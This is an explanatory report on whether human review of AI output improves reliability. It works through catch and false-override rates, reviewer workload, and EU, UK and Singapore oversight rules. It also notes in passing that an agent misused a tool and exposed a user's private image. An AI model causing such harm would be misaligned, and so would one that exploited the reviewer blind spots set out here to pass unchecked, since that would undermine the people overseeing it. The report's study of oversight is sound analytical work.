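# Does human oversight make AI systems more reliable?

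## What human review of AI output is and how to calculate its effect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspected bleed, a lawyer checks a brief that a language model drafted, or an engineer approves a command before a coding program runs it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and many people who design such systems treat it as the last safeguard.

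Researchers disagree about how much human review achieves. Some think an expert's check catches errors that testing missed. Others have seen reviewers approve mistakes or overrule a system that was right, and doubt that review does much good. Still others argue that the reviewer and the AI can't be judged separately, because the patient or client receives the product of both, shaped by the interface, the workload and the procedure around them. For these researchers, the only error rate that matters is that of the combined system. Part of the dispute is about facts and part is about how to calculate the effect of review. The calculation is easier, so it comes first.

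### Reliability and its failures

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey with more than 100 expert contributors, defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. Reliability risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's unintended errors. A tool that suggests film titles and one that suggests drug doses may err equally often but carry very different risks.

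AI systems fail in several ways. They hallucinate, producing false or invented content such as court precedents that do not exist. They make basic reasoning errors, for instance in arithmetic. They also fail on inputs unlike their training data, as when an image classifier mislabels a picture because the lighting changed. Bengio and colleagues add two kinds of failure specific to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent may misuse a tool (one exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside service), and several agents working together may interfere with one another. Attackers can also cause failures deliberately, which is a separate problem from unintended error.

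Bengio and colleagues argue that agent failures can do more damage than chatbot failures because people have fewer chances to intervene. Someone can read a chatbot's bad paragraph before anything happens, but an agent's bad email may have already done harm by the time anyone opens the log. Many developers seem to respond by limiting how much agents do before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

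### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. The paper defines the effectiveness of oversight as the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. This working definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

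Under this definition, a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight, because nobody gave her the task, the training or the time. A supervisor who can see an error but lacks the authority to stop it is not providing oversight either, nor is one who has a stop button but no information. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires cues that are available and that the overseer notices and interprets correctly. Intervention requires a person who is able and willing to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

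People use the one word for three rather different jobs:

- Approving each output. Nothing takes effect until a person has accepted, changed or rejected it.
- Monitoring a running system and taking over. The system acts by itself, and the person interrupts it when something looks wrong.
- Auditing results in aggregate. Someone studies hundreds or thousands of past outcomes and changes the system, or the rules for its use.

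*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) labels these positions "in", "on" and "over" the loop and recommends combining them according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for high values or vulnerable people. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently, into three layers. The real-time layer covers any intervention in a current case, such as a radiologist correcting a patient's report. The systemic layer above it covers monitoring for patterns across cases and redesigning or retraining the system, and the compliance layer covers enforcement of legal and contractual duties.

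What one should measure depends on whether the human approves outputs or audits them. A reviewer who approves outputs can change only those outputs, while an auditor doesn't correct past errors but may lower the rate at which the AI makes new ones. Patients learn very little from a hospital's report of "human oversight" if it doesn't say which job it means.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effective oversight by how much they demand of the overseer. Handover demands the least. A person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection also requires the overseer to recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and AI together outperform either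 alone. The team tried its framework as a template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they identified a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises were descriptive and did not measure whether errors fell.

### The error rate after review

If every error counts the same, three numbers are enough to determine whether human review reduces errors. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

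The definition of *c* includes only errors that the reviewer corrects, because a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to fix it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion on questions where the AI had low confidence still reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Similarly, the definition of *f* includes only correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. If a reviewer doubts a correct output, looks it up and then confirms it, the check takes time but does not increase *f*.

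Now follow the outputs through. A share *e* of them is wrong, and the reviewer misses or fails to repair a fraction 1 − *c* of those. A share 1 − *e* is right, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *f* of those. No other route leads to a wrong final result, so:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Review reduces the number of errors only if this is smaller than *e*, which happens exactly when

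*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The left side represents the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side represents the errors that the reviewer adds. Solving for *e* shows that review reduces the total number of errors only if the AI's error rate exceeds *f* / (*c* + *f*).

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) proves the same identity for an automated checker, so the identity doesn't depend on human psychology. The paper also splits each rate into two factors, which is useful for human reviewers as well. The catch rate is the chance of flagging an error times the chance of repairing it once flagged. The false-override rate is the chance of flagging a correct output times the chance of breaking it once flagged. The AI got 22% of its claims wrong, the checker flagged 82% of those errors, and repair succeeded on 97% of the flagged errors. Hardly any correct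 claims were broken, so the identity predicts a final error rate of 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%.

Two hypothetical cases show that review can either reduce or increase the number of errors. In the first, an AI produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate (*e*) of 10%, and a skilled reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong outputs (*c*) but introduces errors into 2% of the right ones (*f*). The reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 wrong outputs, leaving 20, and introduces errors into 18 of the 900 right ones. The total falls from 100 errors to 38.

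In the second case the AI is much better, with *e* = 1%, but the reviewer is overloaded, with *c* = 30% and *f* = 1%. The reviewer corrects 3 of the 10 errors but introduces about 10 new ones among the 990 correct outputs, which leaves about 17 errors. With those values of *c* and *f*, the break-even point is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the office would do better, by this count, to send out the AI's output without review.

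It is tempting to blame the overloaded reviewer. Swapping the two reviewers shows why that would be unfair.

| Errors per 1,000 outputs | No review | Skilled reviewer (*c* 80%, *f* 2%) | Overloaded reviewer (*c* 30%, *f* 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 10% of cases | 100 | 38 | 79 |
| AI errs in 1% of cases | 10 | about 22 | about 17 |

The result is even worse when the skilled reviewer checks the better AI, because wrongly overriding 2% of its 990 correct outputs adds more errors than the AI made. When errors are rare, almost every output the reviewer checks is already correct, so *f* determines the outcome. A false-override rate with no noticeable effect in the first row makes review do more harm than good in the second.

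When a published study reports only accuracies, the identity can still give a range for how often people overturned correct answers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time. Their final answers were right 76% of the time, so errors rose from 10% to 24%. They must have overturned about 16% of the model's correct answers if they caught none of its mistakes, and about 27% if they caught all of them. Any rate in that range is far too high for a model this accurate.

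### Better than what?

The condition above compares the combined system with the AI alone. People often switch between this comparison and two others without saying so.

The most common comparison is between a person working with AI and the person working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement on this measure human augmentation. This is the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether to buy a tool for doctors who will make the decision anyway. It cannot show whether the doctors' review improves on the tool, because that also requires the AI's unaided score.

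The hardest test compares the combination of person and AI with whichever of the two does better alone. Outperforming both is called complementarity (Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if its loss is lower than both the person's and the AI's on the same cases. If *h* is the error rate of the person working alone, complementarity means that the error rate after review is smaller than both *e* and *h*.

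In the first invented case, the combined system errs in 3.8% of outputs. If the reviewer alone would err in 15%, the combination is more accurate than either the AI or the reviewer alone, which is called complementarity. If the reviewer alone would err in only 3%, the combination is still more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than the reviewer alone. In the second case, the AI alone errs in 1% of outputs and the combination in 1.7%. If the reviewer alone would err in 15%, working with the AI greatly reduces the reviewer's error rate, but the review makes the AI's output less accurate.

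One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the pattern with real people. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) stayed the same, and only the task changed. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. By the identity, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits both results but is still a hypothesis.

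Early research showed that the choice of baseline matters. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) observed that earlier studies had credited AI explanations with making human–AI teams more accurate, but only in settings where the AI alone was better than the best team. Comparisons with the AI alone are still scarce. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments on generative AI and had 1,955 measured differences between people with AI and people alone, but only 171 for which the researchers had also tested the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. A claim that "AI with human review improved results" is therefore unclear unless it states which baseline was used.

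There are good reasons to keep a person involved even where the AI alone would make fewer errors, including the legal, ethical and safety reasons that Vaccaro and colleagues name. These are arguments about who should decide, and they don't change the number of errors.

### When some errors matter more than others

The count itself can mislead, because it treats a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. The repair is simple. Let *S* be the average harm done by the errors that the reviewer catches, had they gone through, and let *T* be the average harm done by the errors that the reviewer adds. Review then reduces total harm when

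*c* × *e* × *S* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *T*.

The overloaded reviewer removed 3 errors per 1,000 outputs and added 9.9, so the review increased the number of errors. But it could still reduce total harm. If the 3 were overdoses, each with a harm of 10 on some agreed scale, and the 9.9 were small inaccuracies introduced by needless rewording, each with a harm of 1, the review prevented 30 units of harm and caused 9.9. At these rates, review reduces total harm whenever the errors it removes are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as those it adds. The skilled reviewer in the first case removed 80 errors and added 18, but would do net harm if the added errors were, on average, more than about 4.4 times as harmful as the removed ones.

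Whether reviewers usually catch the more harmful errors is an empirical question. They do seem to notice large errors more readily than small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors of different sizes in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts flagged 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. This is encouraging, but how noticeable an error is doesn't always match how much harm it does. A misplaced decimal point, for example, can be harmful but easy to miss.

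Harm also has to be weighed against the cost of checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single fields on a scanned document. In this report's terms, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. The skilled reviewer lowers the error rate by 6.2 percentage points. Measuring both cost and loss in time, a check is worth up to 37 minutes if a missed error takes ten hours to fix. If the error takes ten minutes to fix, a check is worth up to 37 seconds, which is too little time to make review worthwhile.

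The amount of human review needed also depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Why the catch rate and the false-override rate do not stay put

The values of *c* and *f* vary, although we have treated them as fixed so far. Most misuse of the formula comes from forgetting this.

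The share of an AI's errors that a reviewer catches depends partly on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer who gets 90% of cases right alone will not necessarily catch 90% of the AI's errors. If the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, such as a faint shadow on a poor scan, the errors are correlated and the review adds little. A less skilled reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI may catch more.

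The two rates also tend to move together. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers separate a signal from noise. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to operators who work alongside automatic alarms in cockpits and control rooms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes the theory's two components as sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before acting. People conflate the two when they call a reviewer "careful." Better training or information can raise sensitivity, but telling reviewers to be more suspicious only lowers the criterion, which raises both *c* and *f*.

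In the standard model, the evidence of error follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another for incorrect ones, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres. If that distance is two standard deviations, a reviewer whose criterion is strict enough to flag only 2% of correct outputs will flag about 48% of errors. If the same reviewer uses a looser criterion and flags 10% of correct outputs, the share of errors flagged rises to about 76%. The effect on reliability can be calculated under the harsh assumption that every flagged error is corrected and every flagged correct output is spoiled. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the strict criterion reduces errors per 1,000 outputs from 100 to about 70, while the looser one increases them to about 114. If the AI errs in 40% of cases, the strict criterion reduces errors from 400 to about 221, and the looser one reduces them to about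 155. The better criterion for a reviewer of the same ability therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, which reviewers seldom know.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on reviewers' workload as an inequality: the number of outputs times the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose 1,000 outputs a week need six minutes each, which is 100 hours, and the staff have 40. They can review 400 outputs properly and pass the rest unread. If they choose the 400 at random, *c* and *f* fall by the same proportion, so the break-even point does not move, but the skilled reviewer of the first case would cut 100 errors to about 75 instead of 38. Alternatively, they can give every output 2.4 minutes, but rushing may well lower *c* while leaving *f* unchanged or raising it.

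Finally, the AI's accuracy affects how carefully people review its output. People check a more accurate AI less partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, but a perfectly rational reviewer would also check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a single-author preprint, models a worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks only for as long as it is worth the time. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if missed, checking is not worth the time once the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts. Above that rate, the worker checks less as the AI improves, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at about 0.85%. The worker's catch rate, *c*, is about 92% when the AI errs in 10% of drafts, 58% at 2% and 15% at 1%. The model is a simplification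 (its worker never spoils a correct draft), and Lijo tested its predictions only on AI reviewers. Still, it shows why a catch rate measured with one AI system may not hold for a more accurate one.

So an organisation has to keep measuring both rates on its own work. Its ordinary records are not enough because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, an institution sees only the errors that its reviewers detect. When an overloaded team starts to miss more errors, fewer appear in the log, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI has improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the catch rate with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the real cases. It argues that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing, so it also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the system with how often the system is wrong.

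That second check catches a reviewer who approves everything, but it would miss the overloaded reviewer from the invented case. That reviewer makes about 13 overrides per 1,000 outputs, which is close to the AI's error rate of 10 per 1,000, yet about 10 of the 13 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. To detect this, someone who does not know what the reviewer changed has to audit the final results, including those for outputs the AI originally got right.

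## The case for expert review as a safeguard

Supporters of expert review do not claim that any person at a screen will do. Their claim concerns a qualified person with a fair chance to do the job, and it rests on four premises:

1. The expert can recognise the AI's errors.
2. The expert has evidence that the AI lacks.
3. The expert has the time and authority to act on that evidence.
4. The expert's corrections are right more often than they are wrong.

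The premise about corrections alone determines whether review helps, because it restates the break-even condition in words. Corrections that replace one wrong answer with another do not affect reliability. In the invented case, 80 of the skilled reviewer's 98 corrections to the weaker AI were right (82%), compared with about 3 of the overloaded reviewer's 13 corrections to the better AI (23%). The other premises are reasons to expect results like the skilled reviewer's.

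### What an expert can see and do

Checking work is often easier than producing it. A lawyer may need a day to write a brief but only minutes to find out whether a case cited in it exists, and a pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose at a glance. Which expert an organisation needs depends on the errors it wants to prevent. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, advise that the reviewer should know the subject if the goal is accuracy and the relevant rules if the goal is legal compliance. They also think some systems work better without constant human intervention, which in software that corrects the colours of photographs would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

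Researchers can directly measure how often experts recognise mistakes by planting known errors in AI output. Experts are least likely to recognise mistakes when their errors are correlated with the AI's, for example when a wrong date in a fluent summary looks right to them too.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a person having evidence that a machine lacks. A formula predicts, from facts such as a man's age and habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it. The example is an exception to the argument for which Meehl is best known, that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as trained clinicians.

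The exception is narrow. Suppose the formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the man will go out, and a freshly broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. If the observer sees that the man has just broken his leg, the odds that he stays home become 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1. If the observer only thinks that he looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay home, the odds that he stays home are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, so the formula's prediction is still more likely to be right.

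The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no question. If an AI's error rate is *e*, new evidence justifies an override only if it is more than (1 − *e*) / *e* times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. That threshold is 9 for an AI that errs in 10% of cases and 99 for one that errs in 1%. Evidence the AI has already used does not count, because the AI's output reflects it.

Private information is therefore a strong argument for expert review when experts know decisive facts and a weak one when they have only hunches. As the AI improves, experts need better information to justify overriding it. Hospital doctors seem likely to have decisive facts. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans and an emergency doctor or radiologist makes the decision. The doctor may also know that the patient fell off a ladder an hour ago, but that advantage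 shrinks if the hospital gives the software the patient's notes. Studies of real overrides can show whether professionals distinguish decisive facts from hunches. Supporters' favorite example is a study of child-welfare hotline staff, who often departed from miscalculated risk scores.

The premise that reviewers have enough time and authority is easier to defend, since an employer can grant both. A hospital can limit each radiologist's caseload and write the power to overrule the software into the job description. But employers may not do so, and a reviewer who must justify every override to a manager but never an acceptance has only formal authority. Research on workload and on how people search for rare errors is relevant to this premise.

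Supporters expect professionals to correct an output only for a good reason. An expert who doubts an output can look it up, order another test or ask a colleague before changing anything, which should keep *f* low. This expectation is reasonable, but only the outcomes of real overrides can show how often people are this careful.

### Unfamiliar cases, repeated errors and rare disasters

An average error rate can hide a cluster of errors. Suppose an AI errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, and 6 of those errors fall among 20 cases unlike anything in its training data. The overloaded reviewer (*c* = 30%, *f* = 1%) raised the total from 10 errors to about 17 by checking all 1,000 cases. Checking only the 20 unfamiliar cases, the same reviewer would remove 1.8 errors on average and add about 0.1, so the total would fall to about 8. The reviewer might also do better with only 20 cases to read. The argument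 assumes that someone can tell which cases are unfamiliar, and that these cases are not just as difficult for the reviewer. People do at least sometimes notice that they have never seen a case like the current one, whereas an AI model may answer confidently anyway.

A single model used in a hundred offices may misread a form the same way in all of them, whereas a hundred caseworkers would misread it in different ways. This is partly an argument against using the model, but it also means that one alert reviewer can prevent many errors at once. Suppose a model mishandles a new type of form that makes up 2% of 100,000 applications, and a reviewer notices the fault only 5% of the time. The chance that the reviewer misses it 60 times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. Sixty such forms will have arrived by about the 3,000th application. If the reviewer then reports the fault and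 someone repairs it, they prevent about 1,940 further errors.

A catch rate of 5% would look useless for single outputs, but it is nearly enough when the same mistake recurs across 60 forms, provided that the reviewer realises the mistake is part of a pattern and has someone to tell. The calculation also assumes that each form is an independent chance to notice the mistake. If the faulty result looks correct to the reviewer, seeing it 60 times won't help.

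The last argument is that some mistakes are far worse than others. If preventing one disaster is worth as much as avoiding 1,000 small mistakes, review is worthwhile even when only one correction in 500 prevents a disaster and the other 499 each add a small mistake. Many people think this way about requiring a second signature on a dangerous prescription, or approval before a program deletes a database. On its own, though, this argument would justify almost any check. Supporting review this way also requires evidence that reviewers catch the disasters, and a bored reviewer may miss one that nobody expected.

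### What the EU AI Act requires

European legislators have adopted much of this view. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. In the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. This aim concerns harm, so the argument from severity fits it better than a count of errors does.

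Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It may build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

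- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. A reviewer who spots a repeated error therefore has someone to tell, as the argument above requires.

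The two articles cover the four premises unevenly. They deal at length with recognising errors and with the power to act, but neither requires the overseer to have any evidence the system doesn't have, or corrections to be right. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but has no clause on under-reliance, which means giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Yet for an accurate system, needless overrides can do more damage than missed errors. The duty on automation bias is also modest, because it is a duty to be aware of the tendency, and a person can be fully aware of it and still have it.

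Legislators went further for remote biometric identification, such as systems that identify people in a crowd by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each verifier would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second wrongly confirms 60% of the false matches that the first did, both will confirm 12%, which is still lower than with one verifier. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each verifier confirms 95% of those and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about 90%. This trade-off makes sense if a wrongful identification is worse than a missed one. However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control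 or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrongful identification in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The oversight rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for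 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore use an older hiring tool for years without meeting Article 14.

The same amendment relaxed a general duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

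### Data protection law and AI agents

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

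The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to place a person between the software and the decision, because doing so may let them escape the restriction even if that person never catches anything. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. That last condition comes closest to the premise about evidence, though the relevant data may be the same data the software used.

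The Commission has proposed GDPR amendments that, according to the law firm Steptoe, would significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. As of early October 2026, they are not law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position. Talks will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

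The UK Parliament replaced the British version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow a wider range of significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. In return, organisations must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act only partly defines that phrase. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and the Secretary of State may specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

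These laws suit decisions that come one at a time, such as a loan or a job application. An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions in an hour, and scientists, officials and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 accepted that people cannot approve each one. The meeting produced ten principles for managing agents, the last of which covers human oversight. It is guidance rather than law, and it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Under this principle, developers should build agents that can pause and ask for input, and deployers should choose a suitable mix of prior approval, live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

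Under the Singapore principle, a deployer may relax the approval requirements for an agent that proves reliable. This is sensible if the agent really is reliable. But if an overloaded reviewer misses an agent's errors, that agent will also have a good record, and the deployer may give it too much autonomy.

### Can a bad reviewer refute the rule?

Critics object that reviewers are often tired, rushed and afraid to overrule a machine. Defenders reply that Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, so an employer who gives one person 400 cases in a morning has broken the rule. They blame such a reviewer's failure on the employer's breach rather than on the rule.

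Defenders of expert review are right about much of the evidence. We can learn little about how a senior radiologist with a manageable caseload would perform from a study of untrained volunteers who reviewed examples for a small fee. Gaube and colleagues, who treat oversight as a possible last safeguard, also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

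But the defence works only if someone can say in advance who counts as competent and supported. If reviewers who miss errors are always judged afterwards to have lacked support, no result could count against the rule. A fair test would fix the reviewers' training, caseload and powers first, then count the errors they catch and the errors they introduce. Poor results under those conditions would be evidence against the view. It is also unclear whether employers can meet the conditions at the volume at which AI works. The scholar Ben Green argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight that such policies ask of them. A requirement that hardly anyone could meet would be a poor safeguard.

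The legal texts do little to settle this because they describe the reviewer's position but set no standard for results. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems "effectively" but sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false-override rate. The AI Act does require providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, so a buyer should learn something about its error rate, *e*, but no one is required to publish the reviewers' catch rate, *c*, or false-override rate, *f*. Article 22 gives people access to a human reviewer, but neither it nor the British test of meaningful involvement sets a standard for how often that reviewer should be right.

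The AI Act provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and the Commission could use them to add detail and ask for evidence of results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test matters a great deal for the overloaded reviewer, who could pass a checklist with a professional qualification, a training certificate and an override button, and still add three errors for every one removed.

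## The case that human review often fails

Laws that require human oversight assume that a person in the right position can do it effectively. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that most of it contradicts this assumption. The article covers public agencies' use of tools that predate the spread of language models, so its evidence about particular systems is dated, but sceptics of oversight still rely on its argument.

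### What Green claims

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green first argues that people are unable to do what these policies expect.

A limit on "solely" automated decisions achieves the least, since a token reviewer may be enough to get around it. Letting officials override the algorithm achieves more, but only if they can tell when it is wrong. The research Green reviews suggests that they often can't, so the power to override guarantees neither a high catch rate nor a low false-override rate. The policies on meaningful input come closest to what defenders of expert review want, which is a reviewer who understands the tool and weighs its output instead of deferring to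 it. Green's practical objection is that experiments on automation bias gave agencies no dependable way to produce such reviewers. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a Financial Times article in which he gave a simpler reason, that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

His second claim is that if review doesn't work, requiring it lends legitimacy to tools whose faults nobody has fixed. The agency using an algorithm and the company that sold it can both answer any complaint by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

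One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a method its maker kept secret. The court allowed such scores as long as judges receive written warnings about their limits and do not treat them as decisive. But a judge can't tell from a general warning whether a particular score is wrong.

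Green's other example is face recognition in Detroit, where the police defended the software partly by saying that investigators check its matches. In January 2020, officers arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after the software produced a false match. The police chief blamed poor detective work.

The second claim is harder to establish than the first because it depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. If the Wisconsin court couldn't have relied on the judge's discretion, it might have banned the scores or allowed them without warnings. Defenders of oversight can also argue that the Detroit police chief was right and that a careful investigator would have cleared Williams in an afternoon. Some psychological evidence does support the mechanism Green proposes. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reviews studies in which people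 felt more comfortable with AI decisions when a human took part. According to the article, even a purely symbolic role can have this effect.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. Then the public would review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require such evidence.

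Suppose an agency's reviewers catch about half of its AI's errors, and the agency wants to measure that rate to within ten percentage points either way. It would need to test them on roughly 100 errors. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a trial of 1,000 cases would contain enough errors, but if it errs in 1%, the trial would need 10,000 cases or 100 deliberately inserted errors. A national benefits agency could easily run such a trial, but a town council buying one tool probably couldn't, and might have to rely on results from elsewhere, with different staff and a different caseload.

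### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, somebody usually takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

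Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. On the Airbus, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that they were blamed out of proportion to the control they had.

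The overloaded reviewer from the invented case is in much the same position. He misses 7 of every 10 errors, and those 7 go out with his approval. An investigator will find his name in the file, but probably not how many other files he had to read that day.

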